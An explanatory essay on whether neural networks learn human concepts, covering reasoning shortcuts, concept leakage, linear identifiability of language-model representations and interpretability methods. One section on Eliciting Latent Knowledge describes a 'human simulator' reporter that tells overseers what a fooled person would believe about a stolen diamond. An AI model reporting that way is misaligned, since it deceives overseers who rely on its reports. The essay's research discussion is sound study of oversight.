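One of their models learned such a code from images of two digits labelled with their sum. Its inference layer gave 8 for symbol 0 paired with itself, so symbol 0 stood for the digit 4. Symbol 7 paired with itself gave 0, so symbol 7 stood for the digit 0. A person could work out the whole code from the sums, but only because they already understood the numbers used as labels.

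The definition allows any shuffle of a concept's values, so it is weaker than the concept alignment of Marconato and colleagues, which requires an order that people can anticipate. It also depends on which concepts the researchers count as the true ones. Bortolotti and colleagues accept that several vocabularies, at different levels of detail, may suit the same task. If the intended concepts were "odd" and "even", the parity extractor would be a complete success. It fails only because the intended concepts are digits, a choice that the images and labels don't determine.

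In some models, developers write the inference layer as a set of logical rules. Other models learn it along with the concepts, and then both stages can go wrong together. A joint reasoning shortcut is a combination of extractor and inference layer that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. For example, if the training data contain no pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, a model can extract the two parities and subtract the second from the first.

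| Pair | In training? | First parity | Second parity | Correct label | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 and 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 7 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

One labelled example of the last kind would rule out subtraction, but not the parity extractor, which also works with the correct rule.

### Counting the wrong models

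We can count the shortcuts in a small version of the task. Suppose that only the digits 0 to 3 occur, that the model applies the same extractor to each image separately, and that its inference layer already has the correct rule.

1. The extractor can preserve every digit's parity. It then outputs 0 or 2 for each of the two even digits and 1 or 3 for each of the two odd ones, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possibilities.
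2. It can instead reverse every digit's parity. This gives another 16, because reversing both parities doesn't affect whether the sum is odd.
3. The model can list the two digits in either order, which doubles the total to 64.

One of the 64 readings is the intended one, so the other 63 are shortcuts. If the model also has to learn the inference layer, the same kind of count gives about 110,000.

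Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts and about 100,000 joint shortcuts for the digits 0 to 4, but these figures fit the four digits 0 to 3. Including the digit 4 raises the counts to 359 and about 116 million. These counts roughly agree with the table in their appendix if the table's $N$ is the number of digits and not the largest digit. An approximate counting program gives about 370 and 116 million there.

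The larger figure exaggerates the problem. With five digits, the inference layer is a table with 25 entries. An extractor that outputs only two symbols uses four of them, and the other 21 can contain anything, so this one extractor accounts for $2^{21}$, or about two million, models that differ only in their unused entries. Ignoring those differences leaves only about 1,500 joint shortcuts. The unused entries matter mainly when an expert overwrites a concept by hand and the inference layer then uses one of them.

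The count also tells us when labels are enough. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no joint shortcuts among models that assign definite symbols, then every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics, including models that spread probability over several symbols. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The true concepts determine the label.
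- If two sets of concepts lead to different labels, the inference layer is less confident about a mixture of them than about at least one of them alone. Many popular designs meet this condition, but not all.

MNIST-Add, the task of adding two digits, has no shortcuts, because adding a digit to itself gives a different sum for each digit (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18). An extractor that used one symbol for two different digits would therefore get at least one of these sums wrong. In the parity task, the label for a repeated digit is always "even", so it can't be used to identify the digit.

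### Right labels, wrong digits

A shortcut that exists in theory might still be rare in training, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained six models on both tasks without concept labels. They matched each model's symbols to the digits they correlated with best, then computed F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Inference layer | Adding: labels | Adding: digits | Parity: labels | Parity: digits |
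|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Given | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Concept bottleneck model | Learned | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explainable neural network | Learned | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | Learned | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| The same with probabilistic logic | Learned | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Ensemble of extractors | Learned | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

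The lowest digit score, 0.07, is what an extractor would get if it recognised parity perfectly and nothing else. Suppose that its symbol for odd digits gets the name "1". It then finds every 1, but only a fifth of the images with this symbol are 1s, so the F1 score for that digit is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

One even digit also scores a third, and the other eight score zero, so the average is about 0.07. A separate measure supports this reading, since both models with this score used only about two of the ten available symbols.

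DeepProbLog had the correct rule from the start, but its digit score was only 0.43. The self-explainable network scored only 0.49 even though it used nearly all its symbols, so a model can confuse digits without merging them into a few symbols.

The pattern was similar for pictures of simple 3D objects, where three models had label scores of 0.99 and concept scores between 0.19 and 0.25. On real driving scenes, two models had concept scores of 0.43 and 0.44, but their label scores were only 0.62 and 0.69. This is weaker evidence of shortcuts, because the scenes may have been too hard for the models.

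The researchers also trained the concept bottleneck model on the biased data, which leaves out pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one, and tested it on those pairs. They varied two kinds of extra supervision. Concept labels name the digit in each image. Rule supervision feeds the true digits straight into the inference layer and trains that layer to give the right label.

| Extra supervision | Label score, familiar pairs | Label score, new pairs |
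|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Every new pair has an odd sum, so a score of 0.01 means the model labelled nearly all of them "even". Concept labels helped, but they don't determine the inference layer's output for digit combinations missing from the training data. Even with both kinds of supervision, the inference layer scored only 0.69 on average when the researchers gave it the true digits of new pairs, and this score varied widely between training runs.

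For the parity task, the researchers tried three methods that need no extra labels: requiring the model to reconstruct the image, encouraging it to use all its symbols equally, and training it to give similar concepts for altered copies of an image. None of these improved the scores for the digits or the inference layer, even in combination. The third method did stop the model from merging digits, but a model can keep ten digits apart without recognising them as people do.

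### How many concept labels break a tie?

If correct answers are compatible with several sets of concepts, a few concept labels may be enough to identify the intended set. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example in which a network has four outputs, $n_0$ to $n_3$, and each must stand for a different digit from 0 to 3. The training task requires that $n_0$ and $n_3$ sum to 3, and that $n_1$ and $n_2$ do too. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Labelling $n_0$ as 0 forces $n_3$ to be 3, which leaves two assignments. A second label, for $n_1$, leaves only the intended one.

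Takemura and colleagues prove that identifying the intended assignment takes at least $\lceil \log_r(k+1) \rceil$ labels in the worst case, where $r$ is the number of possible concepts and $k$ is the number of shortcuts. In the example, $r = 4$ and $k = 7$, so this lower bound is two labels. Labelling every output on which the candidates disagree is always enough, so the example never needs more than four labels.

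It can be hard to find out whether any labels are needed. Swapping two concepts and checking whether the rules still hold can miss other valid assignments. For example, suppose three outputs must each be one more than the last, where 0 follows 2, and the intended assignment is 0, 1, 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy all of them. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules allows only the intended assignment is coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

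They also ran a solver on eight benchmark tasks. Requiring every output to have a different concept removed all the shortcuts in only two of them. For two driving tasks, the solver stopped at its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. The researchers gave it only a few artificial examples of each driving task, so a full training set might exclude many of these shortcuts.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model can learn concepts from one labelled image of each. In one task, the model sees two digits and is told only their sum. A sum of 10 fits nine ordered pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Training includes only pairs in which both digits are odd or both are even.

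Their method makes altered copies of the one labelled image of each digit, passes them through the network, and averages the resulting codes into a prototype. For a new image $x$ with code $f(x)$, the probability of digit $c$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(-\|f(x) - \bar z_c\|^2\big),$$

where $\bar z_c$ is the prototype for $c$. Among the pairs that fit the sum, training then favours those whose digits are close to their prototypes.

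This method recognised 96% of the digits, compared with 27% for a method that searched the possible pairs without labelled images. In another task, the model learned only whether small sudoku boards were valid, and digit accuracy rose from 32% to 99%. An older method that also used prototypes recognised concepts about as well, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the labelled images rather than the new training procedure.

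A single label works well for digits because one 7 looks much like another, so the label for one applies to the whole group. It would work less well for a picture of a red sports car, which resembles other pictures in colour, shape and the kind of object shown. The method therefore needs a network that already groups images roughly as people do, and a person who can label the examples correctly.

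### What concept labels miss

Even if people label every concept in every training image and the model predicts all these labels correctly, each concept may still contain information that its name does not cover. Researchers call this concept leakage. For example, Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Since cats and dogs usually have both, the model should do no better than guessing. But if it represents "fur" as a number between 0 and 1, it might give 0.98 for cats and 0.94 for dogs. The inference layer can use this difference to identify the animal, even though both values count as "fur" when compared with the annotations.

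Earlier researchers blamed this kind of leakage on using continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues attribute it instead to what the feature responds to. A continuous feature that responds only to fur can't reveal the species unless fur itself does. Concept accuracy scores can miss leakage because they only check whether the feature contains the named concept, not whether it contains anything else.

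To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues choose a label $Y$ that depends only on factors outside the named concepts. If $M$ stands for the learned concepts, the leakage is

$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)].$$

The first term is the performance of the best classifier that uses the concepts. The second is the performance of the best guess based only on how common each label is. If the concepts contain only the information their names describe, the two terms are equal.

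Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with dSprites, a collection of pictures of simple shapes. An encoder is trained on shapes in the centre of the picture and then given shapes near the edges. Suppose that the size $s$ is 1 or 2, and that the horizontal position $x$ is −1 on the left, 0 in the centre and 1 on the right. Suppose also that the encoder learns the feature $m = s + x/2$. Because $x$ is always 0 in training, $m$ equals the annotated size in every training picture, but it differs from the size when the shape is near the left or right edge.

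| Size | Position | Feature named "size" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0.5 |
| 1 | Right | 1.5 |
| 2 | Left | 1.5 |
| 2 | Right | 2.5 |

Let $Y$ be the side that the shape is on. A reading of 0.5 means left, 2.5 means right, and 1.5 could be either. If the four cases are equally common, the feature reveals the side half the time. The side is one bit of information, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. We could detect this leakage with a few labelled pictures of shapes near the edges, but not with more labelled pictures of centred shapes.

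Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two quantities:

$$I(M; Y) \le \Lambda \le I(G'; Y).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and $G'$ stands for the factors outside the named concepts. In the example, the lower bound is 0.5 bits and the upper bound is 1 bit, because the position fully determines the side.

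The preprint of their paper then argues that zero leakage proves that the concepts contain no information about $G'$. This relies on the inequality $I(M; Y) \ge I(M; G')$, which is the wrong way round. The concepts are related to the label only through $G'$, so they can't contain more information about the label than about $G'$, which means that $I(M; Y) \le I(M; G')$. For example, suppose instead that $Y$ is whether the shape is in the top or bottom half of the picture, and that this is independent of the shape's size and side. The feature $m$ contains no information about $Y$, so the leakage is zero, but $m$ still contains information about the horizontal position.

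A test that finds no leakage therefore rules out leakage only for the label used in the test. If the concepts contain no information about $G'$, however, no label that depends only on $G'$ can show leakage. Showing that they contain none requires varying the factors outside the vocabulary, including ones that nobody thought to annotate.

### The truthful reporter and the human simulator

A person can settle the parity problem by naming a few digits, but *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) concerns cases where people can't tell which label is right. In its main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the system's internal state may represent the theft.

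The researchers want to train a reporter, a second network that takes the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?". People write the training answers after watching the video. At least two different reporters could fit those answers: a truthful reporter, which translates what the system represents about the diamond, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

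| Situation | Truthful reporter | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, empty stand visible | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a fake | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first two situations, the reporters score equally well. If the third is added, training penalises the truthful reporter for disagreeing with the person's mistaken answer. The bounds that Takemura and colleagues prove assume a source that always returns the intended concept, which the person fails to do in the third row. Better instruments would help people catch more fakes, but a reporter could then simulate a person with better instruments.

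Christiano and colleagues also considered preferring the simpler reporter. This works if translating the system's representation is simpler than modelling a person, but translation may be more complicated if the system represents the world in terms very unlike human concepts.

Later researchers looked for a signal of truth that doesn't depend on human answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe on a language model's activations without labels. They required the probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation to sum to one, as probabilities of truth should, and not to both be 50%. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that these requirements don't single out truth, because a probe can meet both perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana. Such a probe gives "the answer is yes" a probability of 1 when the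 property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and gives "the answer is no" the opposite value. In Farquhar's experiments, probes trained to meet the requirements sometimes picked up a fictional character's opinion instead of the correct answer.

Alex Mallen and colleagues obtained more encouraging results, also in 2023. They trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. In these models, at least, probes trained on prompts without "Bob" could usually recover the correct answer from the middle layers, even when the model's output was wrong. But the researchers had created the mistakes and knew the right answers, so they could check the probes, which someone watching a faked video could not do.

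## Do models that give the same outputs share the same concepts?

The probes that Burns and Mallen trained each read a concept from one model's activations. Such a result would be more informative if every model with the same outputs had to contain the same concept. The classifiers with scores $3r + c$ and $2u + v$ show that models with the same outputs need not contain the same concept, but each produces only one number per picture. A language model produces tens of thousands of probabilities at every step, which constrain its representation much more tightly.

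### Mixing the axes

A language model reads a text $x$ and gives every token $y$ in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a probability of coming next. In the last step, it compares a vector for the text, $f(x)$, with a stored vector for each token, $g(y)$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the products $f(x)^\top g(y)$. Take any invertible matrix $A$, and replace $f(x)$ with $A f(x)$ and $g(y)$ with $A^{-\top} g(y)$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose. Then

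$$\big(A f(x)\big)^\top A^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top g(y),$$

so the new model gives the same probabilities for every text.

For example, suppose a model continues reviews with one of four words. Its text vector is $(s, h)$, where $s$ is 1 for praise and −1 for complaints, and $h$ is 1 for hotels and −1 for restaurants. The token vectors are (1, 1) for "comfortable", (1, −1) for "delicious", (−1, 1) for "noisy" and (−1, −1) for "burnt". Now let

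$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The text vector becomes $(s + h, h)$, and the token vectors become (1, 0), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, 0).

| Review so far | Original vector | Mixed vector | "comfortable" | "delicious" | "noisy" | "burnt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a hotel | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
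| Praise for a restaurant | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Complaint about a hotel | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Complaint about a restaurant | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both models give the four words the scores in the table. After praise for a hotel, for instance, both give "comfortable" a probability of 78%. The first coordinate is sentiment in the original model, but in the mixed model it is 0 both for praise of a restaurant and for a complaint about a hotel, so "sentiment" would be the wrong name for it there.

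### What the outputs do determine

With unlabelled data, curved mixtures of the true factors can fit as well as rotations do. Here the ambiguity stops at linear mixtures, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved for a large family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their proof is short:

1. Suppose that two models, $(f, g)$ and $(f', g')$, give the same probabilities for every text. Then they also agree on the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities. The sum in the denominator cancels in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves
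$$\big(g'(y_i) - g'(y_0)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(y_i) - g(y_0)\big)^\top f(x).$$
2. If the text vectors have $M$ dimensions, choose $M$ such pairs of tokens and make the differences the columns of two matrices, $L'$ and $L$. This gives $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$.
3. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top f(x)$. The same matrix connects the two representations for every text.

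The third step needs the diversity condition, which requires enough tokens, pointing in enough different directions, to fill the space. This takes at least $M + 1$ tokens. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, far more than the minimum. The review model would fail the condition if its only words were "comfortable" and "burnt". Its outputs would then depend only on $s + h$, and another model with the same outputs could store anything about $s - h$.

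Given the full probabilities and enough tokens, the outputs determine the last layer's representation up to multiplication by a single matrix. So if a linear probe can recover sentiment from one model, a linear probe can recover it from every other model with the same outputs. In the mixed review model, subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers sentiment.

But the outputs don't determine which directions are concepts. They don't even determine which texts have similar representations, at least by the usual measure, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine between praise of a hotel and praise of a restaurant is 0 in the original review model and −0.45 in the mixed one. A person who wants to find the sentiment axis therefore has to supply the concept of sentiment, for example as labelled reviews.

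The theorem also covers only the layer just before the output. When Roeder and colleagues compared four versions of GPT-2, they found a stronger linear relationship between the last layers than between earlier ones.

### Properties that equivalent models share

Two models with the same outputs can have different numbers of dimensions, or can fail the diversity condition. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to these cases. It separates the part of each model's representation that affects the outputs from the part that doesn't. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts that affect the outputs. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

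They used this to study the linear patterns that researchers often find in language models. One pattern concerns questions about a text. Suppose we append the query $q$, "Is the text written in English?", to a text $s$. The model represents the query linearly if

$$f(s \text{ followed by } q) = A_q f(s) + a_q$$

for every text, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the text alone can then predict the model's answer. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues prove that if this pattern involves only the part of the representation that affects the outputs, then either all models with the same outputs have it or none do.

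Another pattern is parallelism. The step from "easy" to "easiest" often points in the same direction as the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the part that affects the outputs, these steps are parallel exactly when some non-zero number $\beta$ satisfies

$$\log \frac{p(\text{easy} \mid s)}{p(\text{easiest} \mid s)} = \beta \, \log \frac{p(\text{lucky} \mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest} \mid s)}$$

for every text $s$. Anyone who can see the probabilities can therefore test for this kind of parallelism without opening the model. But the steps may have further components that never affect the outputs, and these needn't be parallel.

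| Pattern in one model | Must other models with the same outputs have it? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe predicts the answer to a query, using only the part that affects the outputs | Yes |
| Two steps between tokens are parallel within that part | Yes |
| Two steps between tokens are parallel in the whole space | No |
| Two texts have a high cosine similarity | No |
| One coordinate follows sentiment and nothing else | No |

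Researchers still keep seeing parallel steps in the whole space. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues suggest that these models may satisfy the diversity condition, or that the training method or architecture makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others. They also point out that nothing in the mathematics depends on meaning, so the step between two random strings of characters could be parallel to the step between two others. People recognise the step from "easy" to "easiest" as a comparison because they already know English.

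### Nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so in practice it matters whether the theorem holds approximately. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that it doesn't if we measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard choice. This is the average log ratio of the first model's probabilities to the second's, weighted by the first model's probabilities. However small a limit we set on the divergence, some pairs of models stay under it even though no linear map relates their representations.

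A small version of their construction has four classes of picture at the corners of a square. The order around the square is cat, dog, car, truck in the first model and cat, car, dog, truck in the second. Each picture's vector has length 1 and points to its class's corner, and the class's vector points the same way with length 10.

| Prediction for a picture of a cat | First model | Second model |
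|---|---|---|
| Cat | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Dog | 45 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| Car | 2 in a billion | 45 in a million |
| Truck | 45 in a million | 45 in a million |

The two models' predictions agree to four decimal places. But in the first model, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the second, the cat and the dog are at opposite corners, and no straight line separates the two groups. A linear probe for "animal" would work perfectly on the first model and fail on the second.

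The exact theorem still holds, because the logarithms of the small probabilities differ greatly. Making the class vectors longer shrinks those probabilities further without changing the pictures' representations. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing this length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. Even after the best linear alignment, the average correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001.

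They also found swapped neighbours in classifiers that they trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one training run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two models performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly equal. This pair therefore shows only that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. The researchers had also restricted the representations to two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes except in a ring.

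Models that are close enough by a stricter measure must have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how the models' log-probabilities vary, which gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones. If two models are within $\epsilon$ of each other by this measure, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\epsilon$, where $M$ is the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, this bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25, and the distance between the two CIFAR-10 models was about 1.55. With 768 dimensions, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.00065. Behaviour can therefore reveal a good deal about a representation, but much of the evidence is in tiny probabilities that a model's users never see.

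### Two ways to draw a skull

None of these theorems apply to the earlier layers of a network. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in those layers. They studied small networks that each draw one picture. The network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. Researchers can also draw a picture of each neuron's activation at every position.

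One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users chose the ones they liked from 15 pictures at a time to be parents, and an evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks that drew them. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent, the usual method, and the two pictures look identical.

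In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides become symmetric only at the output, and earlier neurons show irregular patchworks. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect one another. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

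The difference also appears when someone changes a single weight. In the bred network, changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes an eye wink. In the trained one, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. The intervention here is on the network itself, because changing the input would only produce another pixel of the skull, which is the same for both networks.

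Outputs don't fix the axes, so combining the trained network's neurons differently might reveal a tidy representation. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely because many of the network's patterns are too fine-grained to resemble any part of a skull. They also tried another set of axes, and they changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still produced disorder, while the bred one produced meaningful variations.

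It is less clear how far the result generalises. The networks are tiny, and Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Part of their evidence from language models is that GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but got the same sum wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that newer models fail this way less often, but argue that these models' representations could still be fractured.

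*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that gradient descent can produce partly organised networks if the depth and wiring are right. The researchers repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343. To score a network, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object, such as a skull. Networks pruned by three standard methods scored zero on a skull, a butterfly and an apple, while those pruned by the researchers' method scored above zero on all three. The score is a rough guide, since a weight passes even if changing it has no effect.

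In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first when its activations were hard to compress. This network drew almost the same butterfly as one trained in the ordinary way, but its internal patterns were more regular and symmetric. On a separate task, division modulo 97, a model trained with this penalty needed about a twelfth of the usual training steps to generalise to new problems.

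People may have supplied a similar preference on Picbreeder. Users saw the offspring of each picture, so a network that produced a winking skull when slightly changed was more likely to survive than one that produced noise. If people did supply this preference, the bred network has nameable parts partly because they selected for them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the users with vision-language models. The skull that evolved had a less fractured representation than the one from gradient descent, but lacked features as clear as "mouth opening" or "eye winking". This is weak evidence because it comes from one skull, and the models that chose the pictures had learned from human data.

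### Assuming that concepts produced the text

To get from the matrix $A$ to human concepts, a theory needs an assumption about where text comes from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a set of hidden concepts $c$, each with a limited number of values, generates both a text $x$ and its next token $y$. The concepts may influence one another in any way. A model that has learned to predict perfectly then satisfies

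$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

From this they derive an approximate formula for the representation:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c = c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b.$$

The list in brackets has one entry for every combination of concept values, so 20 yes-or-no concepts give about a million entries. To find the log-probability of a single concept, such as positive sentiment, we would have to add up the probabilities of about half a million combinations and then take the logarithm, which no linear map can do in general.

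Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, replace the long list with one short list per concept:

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1 \mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_\ell \mid x)\big] + b.$$

Twenty yes-or-no concepts now need only 40 entries, and recovering them is a matter of undoing a linear mixture. This relies on three conditions:

- The tokens are diverse enough, as in the theorem for equal outputs.
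- The text almost completely determines the concepts. "The food arrived" would not meet this condition, because it leaves the writer's opinion open.
- For the tokens used in the proof, learning which one comes next hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts.

The condition on the next token is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If learning that the next word is "delicious" rather than "burnt" hardly changed the probability that a review is positive, then by Bayes' rule, learning that the review is positive would hardly change the odds between "delicious" and "burnt". Representing sentiment would then barely help a model predict which of the two words comes next.

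The same problem appears in the mathematics. In the 2025 formula, the part that carries the concepts comes from the differences

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid y_j)}\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(c \mid y_0)}\big[\log p(c \mid x)\big].$$

A lemma in *Concept Component Analysis* proves that, under its conditions, such differences shrink to zero. The approximation error also shrinks, but the conditions don't ensure that it shrinks faster than the term it is supposed to be small compared with. The theorem therefore gives only weak support for expecting representations to encode concepts in this way, and the evidence is mainly experimental.

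Like the recovery theorems for unlabelled data, this one would apply equally to variables that nobody could name. It concerns human concepts only because Liu, Gao and colleagues define a concept as a hidden variable whose values correspond to attributes that people can interpret, such as tense or topic.

Their method, also called Concept Component Analysis, tries to undo the mixture without labels. Since many mixtures fit the same representation, they favour sparse solutions, as a sparse autoencoder does. But a log-probability of 0 means a concept value is certain, not absent, so they apply this preference after converting the features back to something like probabilities. For the conversion, they use smooth substitutes for the exponential function, because the exponential itself makes training unstable.

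They trained the method on activations from several small language models and tested it on 27 contrasts between texts, each designed to change a single concept. For each concept, they trained a linear probe on the contrast and measured the correlation between the probe's output and a feature learned without labels. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for the method's best version, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The new features often did better on 113 classification data sets with few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. The new features also did better on nearly all of eight further data sets where the test examples differed from the training ones.

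These results suggest that the method finds directions close to some distinctions people make. But the comparison depends on the probes, which depend on contrasts people had already chosen and named. A feature outside the 27 contrasts could represent another human concept, a regularity with no name, or noise that fits equally well, a possibility that Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

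## Does looking inside the model settle the matter?

Two models with the same outputs can have different representations, but each model has only one, and anyone with the weights can read and change every number in it. This access is enough to show whether a classifier computes with $r$ and $c$ or with $u$ and $v$. However, more than one description in terms a person would use may still fit the model.

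### What a probe, an ablation and a description show

Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, which Joshi and colleagues adopt, helps sort the usual methods by the evidence they provide. Suppose a researcher thinks that a feature $h$ of a language model means "this request is harmful" and that it makes the model refuse.

| Method | Question it answers | Level | What it leaves open |
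|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Does $h$ predict refusal? | Association | Whether the model uses $h$ |
| Written description of the feature | Does the description predict which texts activate $h$? | Association | Whether $h$ affects refusal at all |
| Ablation (removing $h$) | Does the model refuse less often without $h$? | Intervention | Whether other parts could do the same job |
| Steering (raising $h$) | Does the model refuse more often with more of $h$? | Intervention | Whether $h$ also carries other concepts |

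If $y$ records whether the model refuses and $h$ is the value of a feature, a successful probe shows that $h$ carries information about $y$, so $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Ablation and steering test whether setting the feature to a chosen value $\tilde h$ changes how often the model refuses, by comparing $p(y)$ with $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$. Even an accurate description of a feature is evidence only about when the feature is active, and descriptions can score well on random structure.

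Ablating or activating part of a model can mislead when another part does the same job. Suppose two neurons each detect harmful requests, and the model refuses if either is active. Removing one neuron would not stop the refusals, so it could seem unused even though the model was using it. Activating one would cause a refusal, which could make that neuron seem necessary when the model could have refused without it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and cites evidence that redundant pathways in language models compensate for ablated parts.

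Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened on a single prompt. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt with different activations, whereas a doctor can't find out how the same patient would have fared without a treatment. But a question about a concept, such as "Would the model have refused if it had represented this request as harmful?", has no answer until someone decides which activations count as representing harm and which others to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that answering such a question requires a model of the mechanism as well as an experiment.

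### Many circuits for one small function

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a network runs. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces some behaviour, and then work out what each part does.

A tiny network shows why more than one answer can fit. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If $n$ is the number of inputs that are 1, the network's two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = n$ and $h_2 = \max(0, n - 0.5)$, and its output is $3h_1 - 4h_2$.

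| Inputs equal to 1 | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

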